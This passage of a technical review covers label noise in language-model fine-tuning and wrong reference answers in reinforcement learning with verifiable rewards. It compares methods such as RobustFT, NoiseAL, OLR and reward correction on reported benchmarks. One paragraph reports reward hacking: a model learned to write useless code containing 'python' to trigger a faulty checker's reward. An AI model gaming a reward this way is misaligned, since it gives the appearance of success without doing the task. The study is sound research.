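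In Luo and colleagues' table, SelfSelect had mixed results compared with plain fine-tuning. It did better in nine of the 15 settings, including all three on ARC, and tied in one. At 70% noise on ARC, it was 15 points ahead, but it did much worse on PubMedQA at 30% and 70% noise. The paper nevertheless says that SelfSelect did worse than plain fine-tuning, and concludes that language models can't identify noise effectively by themselves.

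### When the model knows little about the task

RobustFT depends on the model's own answers to find and replace wrong labels, so it should be less reliable on tasks the model does badly. Luo and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model that scored only 39.9% on FPB before fine-tuning.

| Model on FPB | Untouched | Plain fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.9 | 56.2 / 49.4 / 31.3 | 66.1 / 59.4 / 46.8 |
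| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

With the small model, RobustFT's score falls by 19.3 points between 30% and 70% noise. On MMLU, the score starts at 54.9% and falls by only 0.6 points.

The earlier estimate of how many wrong labels pass the checker shows why a weak model might have this problem. With three options and symmetric noise, a wrong label matches a wrong answer half the time. At 70% noise, if the model is right 40% of the time, 12% of all labels would be trusted and correct, and 21% would be trusted but wrong, so 64% of the trusted labels would be wrong. At 30% and 50% noise, 24% and 43% of the trusted labels would be wrong. For a model that is right 75.5% of the time, like the larger Llama, the shares would be 6.5%, 14% and 27% at 30%, 50% and 70% noise.

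This can't be the full explanation. The same method gives similar shares of wrong labels for the larger model on MMLU, yet RobustFT loses less than a point there between 30% and 70% noise, compared with 8.2 points on FPB.

RobustFT still improved the small model at every noise rate. Plain fine-tuning also helped at 30% and 50% noise, because a model that does little better than guessing has a lot to learn even from faulty labels. But such a model is also the least able to tell which labels are faulty. Luo and colleagues didn't report SelfLabel results for the small model, so it is unclear whether the labels or the practice in answering helped more.

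### Why three-option tasks collapse

At 70% noise, the damage from plain fine-tuning depends heavily on the number of possible answers.

| Data | Options | Score from guessing | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four | 25 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 40.3 |
| ARC | Four | 25 | 42.9 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| PubMedQA | Three | 33 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| FPB | Three | 33 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 35.6 |

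Every model still does clearly better than guessing when there are four options, but all of them score about as well as a random guess when there are three. Gemma had scored 83.1% on FPB before fine-tuning.

At 70% symmetric noise, 300 of every 1,000 labels are correct. On MMLU and ARC, these still outnumber the labels for any one wrong option. On PubMedQA and FPB, each wrong option gets more labels than the correct one, because 70% is just above the (K − 1)/K limit.

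Luo and colleagues don't state their noise rule, but these scores also give a hint about it. Under pair-flip, 700 labels would go to the same wrong answer, and plain fine-tuning should have pushed accuracy well below one in three. The scores are close to guessing, which fits scattered errors better.

Label counts explain the results less well at 50% noise. For every 1,000 PubMedQA questions, the correct answer should have 500 labels and each wrong one 250, yet the larger Llama scored only 36.7%. Uneven classes may be part of the reason. If the true answer is "maybe" for only 100 of 1,000 questions, symmetric noise leaves 50 correct "maybe" labels and adds 225 wrong ones, so the model sees "maybe" almost three times as often as it should.

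On PubMedQA at 70% noise, RobustFT beats the untouched model by three points, which is odd because symmetric noise at that rate leaves almost no information about the right answer in the labels. If the noise was symmetric, the gain must come mostly from the model's own answers. Running RobustFT on completely random labels would test this. If it still gained three points, the method would be training the model on its own careful answers, with little contribution from the dataset's labels.

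### What the comparison leaves unclear

The results include no run on clean data, so readers can't separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning can lower a score even when every label is correct, as it did for Qwen3-4B on school maths problems. Extending the trend to zero noise doesn't help much, because the curve may well flatten before then. On MMLU, a straight line through the plain fine-tuning scores at 30% and 50% noise would reach 77.5% at zero noise.

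A run on clean data would also show how much of the lost accuracy a method recovers. At 70% noise on MMLU, RobustFT would recover 96% of the loss if plain fine-tuning on clean data scored 69%, and 80% if it scored 75%.

The main tables give one score per setting, with no repeated training runs or measure of variation. Some of the scores are hard to explain by label noise alone. With RobustFT, Gemma scored 91.8%, 80.8% and 87.7% on FPB at 30%, 50% and 70% noise. The rise of about seven points between 50% and 70% may be due to a typing error or an unlucky run. NoiseAL also scored slightly higher on MMLU at 70% noise than at 50%.

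The choice of test questions adds uncertainty too. With 1,000 questions, a score of 67% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing two models on the same questions allows a more precise comparison, but a one-point gap between RobustFT and NoiseAL is still weak evidence without repeated runs. RobustFT's consistent lead across 15 settings is stronger evidence, though bad tuning of NoiseAL throughout could also explain it.

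RobustFT has two reported scores for the larger Llama on FPB at 70% noise: 76.2% in the main comparison and 73.2% in the comparison of models. It is unclear from the reported gains which is correct, because the 0.9% gain over the untouched model matches 76.2% and the 110% gain over plain fine-tuning matches 73.2%. If 73.2% is correct, RobustFT is 2.3 points worse than the untouched model and only 0.4 points better than NoiseAL.

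NoiseAL trains small text classifiers, and Luo and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they adapted it to Llama, what model relabelled the data, or how they handled DROP's free-text answers. NoiseAL's scores of around 66% on MMLU are close to those of Llama without fine-tuning, so they probably come from a Llama model fine-tuned on data that some version of NoiseAL had cleaned.

The adaptation matters because NoiseAL's developers tuned several of its settings separately for each dataset. The scores at 30%, 50% and 70% noise therefore apply to one unspecified adaptation, and they can't be combined with Yuan and colleagues' results at 20% and 40% in a single curve.

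### What a clean development set is worth

The original NoiseAL tests have a different problem. Yuan and colleagues used clean development sets to select results, and some of those sets are large. Trec has 500 development questions for 4,952 training questions, and 20ng has 7,527 development posts for 9,051 training posts. Someone with that many trusted labels would probably want to train on them.

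Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, measured how much difference this makes on eight English datasets that came with error-prone labels, mostly from simple rules such as keyword matching. They trained RoBERTa on these labels with plain fine-tuning and with four noise-robust methods. One of the best was COSINE, in which the model learns from its own predictions.

#### Selecting a model without clean labels

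All five approaches beat the rules that had produced the labels when the team chose settings and stopping points on clean data. When the team used noisy development labels instead, the approaches barely beat the rules. Choosing settings at random worked about as well as using the noisy labels.

This looks very different from the results of Toner and Storkey, who found noisy held-out labels almost as useful as clean ones for image classifiers. The type of error probably explains the difference. A keyword rule makes the same mistakes in the training and development data, so a model that copies the rule gets a good development score.

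Toner and Storkey's approach can also fail at 70% noise. In two of their tests, noisy and clean development sets led to equally good models as long as the correct class was the most common label, but the results diverged as soon as it wasn't. With 70% symmetric noise, the accuracy gap between two models measured on noisy labels is the true gap multiplied by 0.07 for four options (as in MMLU) and by −0.05 for three (as in FPB). A model that is 20 points better on clean labels would look 1.3 points better on noisy MMLU labels and one point worse on noisy FPB labels.

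#### Training on the clean labels instead

When Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the clean development sets, it beat all the noise-robust methods in almost every case. Those methods used the same clean labels for selection and a much larger set of noisy examples for training.

The team then reduced the number of clean labels. With fewer than five per class, COSINE beat training LoRA adapters on the clean labels alone. With ten per class, which is only 60 questions for the six-class Trec dataset, clean-only training was better on three of the four text-classification tasks. Finding names in text sometimes took more clean data. On one dataset, clean-only training needed 400 sentences to overtake COSINE, still only 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences that COSINE used.

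Clean-only training didn't need a development set either. The team fixed the settings in advance, trained for 6,000 steps and tested the final model.

A developer can also use both kinds of data by training on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues tried this with plain fine-tuning and two of the noise-robust methods. Plain fine-tuning improved the most and then matched or beat the more complicated methods, even with five clean examples per class. With 50 per class, training on the noisy labels first added less than one point over training on the clean labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

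The second stage works mainly by contradicting what the model learned in the first. Results fell substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels matched the noisy ones, and were best when about half did. A developer with time to check a few hundred labels should therefore include plenty that look wrong. Checking only those would be risky, because results on one dataset, Trec, were poor when every clean label differed from the noisy one.

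#### A reply using harder tasks

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these results depend on easy datasets with few classes. They first repeated the earlier experiment and got a similar result. On four of six existing datasets, training on clean labels alone needed fewer than 200 of them to match training that also used noisy labels.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two harder tasks, BANKING77, with 77 kinds of bank query, and Amazon31, with 31 kinds of product. On both, clean-only training had not caught up with the noisy-label models after 1,000 labels. The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because they count labels per class, and 1,000 labels is only 13 per class for BANKING77 and 32 for Amazon31. Zhang and colleagues also set clean-only training a harder target, since their noisy-label models could train on the clean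 labels too.

Their results on ChemProt, a set of scientific texts labelled with ten kinds of relation between chemicals and proteins, show how noisy data becomes less useful.

| Clean labels | Clean only | Noisy labels, then clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| 401 | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| 1,607 | 81.6% | 82.0% |

The noisy data adds 12 points with 100 clean labels, but about half a point with 803 or more. Better labelling rules can extend the benefit. Rewriting some of the ChemProt rules raised the precision of the noisy labels from 55% to 63%, and roughly doubled the number of clean labels needed to match the F1 score from training with the noisy labels, from 800 to 1,600.

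Noisy labels can also help when some classes are very rare. In a set of contract terms where over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, 200 clean labels include fewer than 20 for the other eight classes combined. Training on clean labels alone gave an F1 score of 34.7, compared with 58.2 for training on noisy labels and then clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues make a good case that noisy labels are worth having for difficult tasks. Most of their tests used ordinary fine-tuning on the noisy labels and then on the clean ones, and two more elaborate methods didn't consistently do better. Their results therefore support using noisy data more strongly than they support using complicated methods.

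ChemProt also allows a rough comparison with NoiseAL, which scored 71.0% on it with labels generated by rules. Yuan and colleagues had 1,607 clean development labels for that dataset. Zhang and colleagues scored 81.6% by training only on that many clean labels. A better base model may have helped them, but a gap of more than ten points suggests that selection was a poor use of the clean labels.

On Trec, NoiseAL reached 96.4% at 40% symmetric noise. Its 500 clean development questions amount to about 83 per class. Yuan and colleagues didn't report BERT's score after training on those questions, either alone or after the noisy data. Without these two baselines, it is hard to say how much of NoiseAL's nine-point gain over plain BERT a developer could get just by training BERT on the clean questions.

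### Controls for a sound test

- Report the untouched model and plain fine-tuning on clean labels, and give gains in points over both.
- Stop plain fine-tuning at a sensible time, using the same selection data as the method under test.
- Run the method on clean data to see whether it removes useful examples, and on random labels to see whether it uses the labels at all.
- Include a version that trains on the model's own answers. If another model does the relabelling, test that model on the task too.
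- Count every clean label used for selection. Then train on those labels alone, and again after training on the noisy data.
- Publish the noise rule, the realised noise rate and the number of wrong labels left after cleaning.
- Repeat the noise and the training with several seeds, and publish every score.
- Describe how rival methods were adapted, and give them the same tuning effort.

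## Wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repair a model that had trained on corrupted solutions, but they had the correct final answer to every training problem. When some of the reference answers are wrong, the same kind of training can reward mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way to train models to reason. It repeats these steps:

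1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model.
2. Compare each final answer with the reference, usually with a program. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. Turn the rewards into advantages, which measure how well each answer did relative to the others in its group.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

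In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The right answer to the earlier question about a car's average speed is 40 km/h. Suppose the model answers eight times and gives 40 five times, 45 twice and 50 once. The table shows the advantage of each answer for four possible reference answers.

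| Reference | Each 40 (right) | Each 45 | The 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (right) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 45 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 50 (wrong) | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 90 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference is 45, training pushes the model towards 45 and away from all five right answers. If the reference is 50, the push towards the single matching answer is even larger, because rarer matches get larger advantages. If the reference is 90, no answer matches, so every reward is 0 and the question has no effect on the model. GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in this case. A wrong reference in reinforcement learning therefore affects the model only if the model sometimes gives that answer, whereas every wrong target affects it in supervised fine-tuning.

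### The 2025 claims of robustness

Two papers from 2025 suggested that bad rewards do surprisingly little harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
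| Matching the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

To get incorrect answers, the team took the model's majority answer to each question and kept only the questions where it was wrong.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on a share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise.

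Neither result held for every model. Shao and colleagues found that incorrect and random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions.

#### Why a coin toss might help

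Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

A 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this shift to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can rise all the way to 100%, an 11% increase, but can fall only to 72%. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random pushes up and down therefore don't quite cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

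Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random or incorrect rewards gave unstable results. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a maths competition held after the model's training data ended, also fit this explanation. The weaker rewards changed accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

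Researchers still disagree about the effects of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters. It reports an experiment in which models received strings of random tokens and were rewarded at random. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

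### Correct answers among the "incorrect" ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the answers that *Spurious Rewards* had treated as incorrect. They read 20 at random and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer because it was written in a different form.

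They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, and used a program and GPT-5 to compare the supposedly incorrect answers with these lists. A manual check of 100 results from the final version of this procedure found no errors. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data because the answers were correct or probably correct, leaving 12,769 questions with wrong references.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on this cleaned-up set of wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of competition problems. The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answers. With several attempts at each problem, its accuracy was up to 6.1 points lower than before training, while the model trained on correct answers improved.

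Lower noise rates did less damage, but Zhu and Kang found no safe level. The average drop was 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%.

The correct answers in the earlier dataset probably explain only part of its better result. On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues found a 5-point gap between correct and incorrect references, and Zhu and Kang found a 9-point gap. If the score falls linearly with the noise rate, removing the 16.4% of answers that were correct should lower it by only about 1.5 points. The contamination doesn't affect the coin-toss result, which used no reference answers.

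Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers. Training on these left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before. A random number should rarely match a sampled answer, but the few accidental matches may have done a lot of harm. Zhu and Kang sampled 16 answers per question, and a single match in a group of that size gets an advantage of 3.87.

#### Better algorithms at 50 percent noise

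Zhu and Kang also tested five variants of GRPO with half of the reference answers wrong. Some change the clipping, some discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and one, PGFC, corrects for a known error rate, which Zhu and Kang set to the true noise rate. None, including PGFC, beat basic GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

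#### Real errors in database queries

The maths errors were all made by a model. To test human errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries. They took 600 training items at random. One author proposed corrections and another checked them, and they corrected 372 items, or 62%.

They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. An answer earned a reward if its query returned the same result as the reference query. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. PGFC didn't consistently help here either, and it made one model significantly worse.

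The test set has 498 questions, so a single gap of 5.7 points could be partly due to chance, but all five models showed a loss. The share of wrong rewards may also have been well below 62%, because a faulty query can still return the right result on a given database.

### The point where learning reverses

A faulty reward can be a false positive, which rewards a wrong answer, or a false negative, which gives a right answer nothing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the rates of these two errors into one number:

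J = 1 − FP − FN.

FP is the share of wrong answers that are rewarded, and FN is the share of right answers that aren't. The average reward is 1 − FN for a right answer and FP for a wrong one, so J = 1 − FN − FP is the difference between the two averages.

In the simplest version of their theory, the model's probability p of answering wrongly changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, the model improves. At zero it drifts, and below zero it learns to answer wrongly.

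Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts on its programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
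| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The evidence is stronger for the reversal below zero than for the other half of the theory, which predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy and that noise only slows it down. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the scores were still far apart. Rad and colleagues also show that the final accuracy depends on J if training includes a KL penalty, a common addition that keeps the model close to its starting version.

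At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite their formulas for late training in support, but those formulas predict faster progress without false negatives, which would make false negatives the more harmful error. A better explanation is that early in training, when most answers are wrong, a checker with many false positives makes the rewards vary widely, and dividing by the larger σ weakens the signal.

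#### A wrong reference makes J negative for its question

The theory treats errors as independent, but a wrong reference causes the same errors every time the question comes up. In the car example with 45 as the reference, no right answer earns a reward, so FN is 100%. Two of the three wrong answers earn one, so FP is 67% and J is −0.67.

If half the references in a dataset were like this and the rest were correct, J would average 0.17, but no single question would have that value. Training would push the model toward the right answer on the clean questions and toward a wrong one on the others, so the average would not mean slow but steady learning on every question. The overall result would depend on how much of what the model learns from the clean questions generalizes.

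### Correcting the reward

When errors are random and their rates known, a developer can correct the reward much as backward correction does for a two-class loss:

corrected reward = (r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.5 and a reward of 0 to −0.17, so that right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so practical versions apply their corrections after it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the flip rates and then removes the bias from the training signal.

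PGFC is a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in a test where the checker rejected answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

These corrections use overall error rates, which don't reveal which references are wrong. That is probably why PGFC didn't help in Zhu and Kang's tests.

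### Replacing references during training

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* tries to fix individual references. It calls a wrong reference "active" if the model sometimes gives that answer and "inactive" if it never does. In its experiments, the model's majority answers at first became more accurate at a similar pace on questions with right and wrong references, probably because skills learned on the questions with right references also help on the others. The questions with wrong references fell behind later.

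The method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses this early period:

1. Train on the given references for about five epochs. After each one, record the model's most common answer to every question and the share of attempts that gave it.
2. Fit a straight line to those shares and check that it rises by more than a set amount per epoch, such as 0.05.
3. Check that the current most common answer has also been the most common one over the question's history.
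4. If both tests pass, use that answer as the reference. Otherwise keep the original.

Suppose the reference answer to the car question is 45. The model makes eight attempts at the question in each of five epochs, and answers 40 in three, four, five, five and then six of them. A line fitted to the share of attempts that answer 40 rises by 0.0875 per epoch, so OLR replaces 45 with 40.

The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths questions. They used wrong reference answers that the model either was unlikely to produce (inactive noise) or had just given (active noise). The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

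| Noise rate | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR helped in every setting. At 50% active noise, over 90% of the answers it selected were correct. With 4,000 questions and the same noise rate, it raised scores by 3.6 points under active noise and 5.6 under inactive noise. But OLR scored higher at 50% active noise than at 30%, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

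The TTRL baseline does not use the references and instead rewards the model for matching its own current majority answer. It scored 36.9%, which is better than plain GRPO with half the references wrong. OLR is clearly better than TTRL at 50% noise, but it leads by only 0.3 points at 70% active noise and is almost 12 points behind at 90%. On three tests outside maths, TTRL scored 57.7% and OLR scored 53.9% at 50% active noise.

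At 50% active noise, small-loss selection scored 18.1%, well below the 34.8% from choosing questions at random. In RLVR, a small loss often means that all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so the method picks questions the model can't learn from.

Training a model on its own majority answers also has risks. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy rose and then fell rapidly, as the majority answers became less accurate and training reinforced the mistakes. Masking the wrong majority answers kept training stable, but that requires knowing which answers are wrong. OLR uses its two tests to guess which ones are.

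### Where the papers conflict

For random errors, Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings of robustness invalid. In a later paper, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Python problems and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group of answers. The average loss was within one point at noise rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%. They used only 90 test problems, so the true losses could be a few points larger.

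Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At 30% noise, the reward signal is 40% of its normal strength but still favors correct answers. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time a question appeared, so a question that got inverted rewards in one epoch would usually get correct ones in the next, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong in every epoch.

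Flipping rewards also favors all wrong answers equally, much as symmetric noise scatters wrong labels over many classes, whereas a wrong reference rewards one particular answer, as pair-flip does. Zhu and Kang's references were especially harmful because they were the model's most common mistakes. The model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct references, so it could collect rewards without learning anything new.

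Gupta and Joshi also conclude that differences in the type of noise explain most of the conflict. Rad, Lv and Plesner and their colleagues studied random flips, while Zhu and Kang studied errors tied to particular questions. The same distinction matters for faulty checkers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic and found that moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to write useless code that triggered the reward. Consistent errors aren't always this harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the incomplete tests that come with a real coding benchmark. According to Gupta and Joshi, accepting wrong programs in that study inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on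 new problems.

The type of noise doesn't explain all the results, and the starting model clearly matters too. Coin-toss rewards have a J of zero and should produce no improvement. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points with them, but Shao and colleagues' model gained 21.4. Similarly, flipping 30% of the rewards gives a J of 0.4, which should only slow learning, yet Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. The evidence on the starting model's effect is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

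OLR's results are also compatible with Zhu and Kang's. OLR's theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference. Zhu and Kang's dataset contains only questions where the wrong reference was more likely, so the model's majority answer would usually agree with that reference and OLR would leave the reference in place. The active noise in OLR's tests was also milder in one respect, because the experimenters generated the wrong references during training, and these could change between epochs. Running OLR on Zhu and Kang's data would show whether it can correct mistakes that the model already favours.

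## Tests on errors made by people, rules and models

The gains from most remedies for wrong labels were measured on injected noise, and real mistakes may have different effects. In reinforcement learning, for example, the correction Zhu and Kang tried on people's faulty database queries didn't consistently help. The clearest test of whether success on injected noise carries over to real mistakes is to put both kinds of error into the same dataset at the same rate.

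### Misfiled products in AlleNoise

Rączkowska and colleagues built such a test from listings on Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. Their dataset, AlleNoise, contains 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories. Sellers had listed about 15% of the products in the wrong category, for example putting a mobile phone under phone batteries and a face serum under face masks.

The team found 74,094 misfiled products through customer complaints and a clean-up by Allegro's category experts. It then added 428,216 popular products from the same categories, because experts check popular listings closely. The 15% rate therefore depends partly on how the team sampled the catalogue.

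For comparison, the team flipped 15% of the corrected labels in four ways: symmetric, pair-flip, nested-flip and matrix-flip noise. Nested-flip noise moves a product to another category with the same parent, such as from summer tyres to winter tyres. Matrix-flip noise moves it to a category that a trained classifier tends to confuse with the right one.

The team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT, for ten epochs on each version and tested it on correct labels. The table shows the accuracy of plain fine-tuning and five of the nine remedies, in percent, averaged over five splits of the data.

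| Method | Clean labels | Symmetric | Nested-flip | Matrix-flip | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.85 | 71.97 | 71.77 | 70.75 | 63.71 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 74.81 | 72.15 | 73.07 | 72.02 | 63.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 74.63 | 73.28 | 71.40 | 70.55 | 63.63 |
| Clipped cross-entropy | 74.80 | 73.01 | 71.62 | 70.61 | 63.73 |
| Co-teaching | 74.85 | 72.42 | 71.55 | 70.57 | 63.32 |
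| Self-paced learning | 74.85 | 72.56 | 67.57 | 65.58 | 59.10 |

Early-learning regularisation pulls the model towards its own earlier predictions. The Jensen–Shannon loss falls between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, and clipped cross-entropy caps the loss of any one example. Self-paced learning drops the 15% of examples with the highest loss in each batch.

Real errors lowered the accuracy of plain fine-tuning by 11.1 points, almost four times as much as symmetric noise at the same rate. The drop was also larger than with 40% symmetric noise, which left accuracy at 67.3%.

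The best method for each kind of synthetic noise gained about 1.3 points. On real errors, the largest gain from any of the nine methods was 0.02 points, far less than the variation between splits. These methods can work well in other conditions, such as 40% pair-flip noise, where early-learning regularisation raised accuracy from 55.2% to 66.1%.

The team's tuning may have made the remedies less effective. The team chose settings by their accuracy on validation products whose given label was correct, which doesn't reward a method for overcoming a wrong label. For instance, the setting chosen for co-teaching delayed its selection of examples until epoch 8 of 10. But the same settings produced gains on synthetic noise, so tuning probably isn't the whole explanation.

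Machine translation doesn't explain the accuracy gap between clean and noisy labels either. Translating the titles from Polish to English lowered accuracy, but the gap was almost the same in both languages (11.4 points in Polish and 11.1 in English).

#### Repeating the sellers' mistakes

Rączkowska and colleagues also measured how often the model repeats errors on products it has never seen. They took the held-out products with a wrong label and calculated

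(predictions that match the wrong label) / (held-out products with a wrong label).

If sellers had misfiled 100 held-out phones under batteries, and the model put 70 of them there too, the measure would be 70%.

A high value means the model has learned a rule that produces the sellers' mistakes. The team calls the measure memorisation, but the model can't have memorised the labels of products that were not in its training data.

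Under symmetric and pair-flip noise, the measure stayed close to zero. It was between 2% and 8% under the two more realistic kinds of synthetic noise. With real errors, it rose throughout training and reached as much as 70%.

This could account for most of the lost accuracy. About 15% of the test products were originally misfiled. If the model repeats the seller's mistake on 70% of these, it gets at most 30% of them right. A model trained on clean labels gets about 75% of all products right, and if it does equally well on the misfiled ones, the repeated mistakes cost at least

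0.15 × (75 − 30) = 6.8 points.

Models trained with some of the remedies, including self-paced learning, repeated fewer of the labeling mistakes but got more of the correctly listed products wrong. Their overall accuracy was lower than that of models trained with plain fine-tuning.

#### Where the errors are

The error rate averages 15% but varies widely between categories. Fifty-six percent of the products are in categories where fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong, while 11% are in categories where more than 40% are wrong. In the worst categories, wrong labels outnumber correct ones. None of the four kinds of synthetic noise produced many categories like that.

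The team thinks most of the problems come from two kinds of category, specialised and familiar. Sellers often list specialised products in more familiar categories. They put safety shoes under derby shoes, ankle boots or "other", which leaves the model few correctly labelled safety shoes to learn from. Familiar categories therefore contain many products that belong elsewhere, such as all-season tyres listed as summer tyres.

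Small categories also help explain why methods that discard examples did badly. Some categories have only five products in the dataset, so a filter that drops the highest-loss examples can easily remove most of what the model could learn about those categories.

### NoiseAL on rule-made and rare errors

NoiseAL shows a similar contrast on Trec, the question-classification dataset. Yuan and colleagues report 96.40% accuracy with 40% symmetric noise. When heuristic rules supplied the labels, of which 38.56% were wrong, NoiseAL scored 78.84%.

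The two tests had nearly the same noise rate, but they differed in set-up as well as in the source of the errors. The 17.6-point gap therefore can't be attributed to the type of error alone, which makes it weaker evidence than the AlleNoise results.

NoiseAL's design suggests why errors made by rules would be difficult for it to handle. Suppose a rule labels every question containing the word "name" as being about a person. It will mislabel "What is the name of Peru's capital?" and every similar question in the same way. Both small classifiers can learn this rule quickly and become confident in the wrong labels, which then have low losses. The questions then enter the clean set, so GPT-3.5 never relabels them. They may also appear in its prompts as examples of correct labelling.

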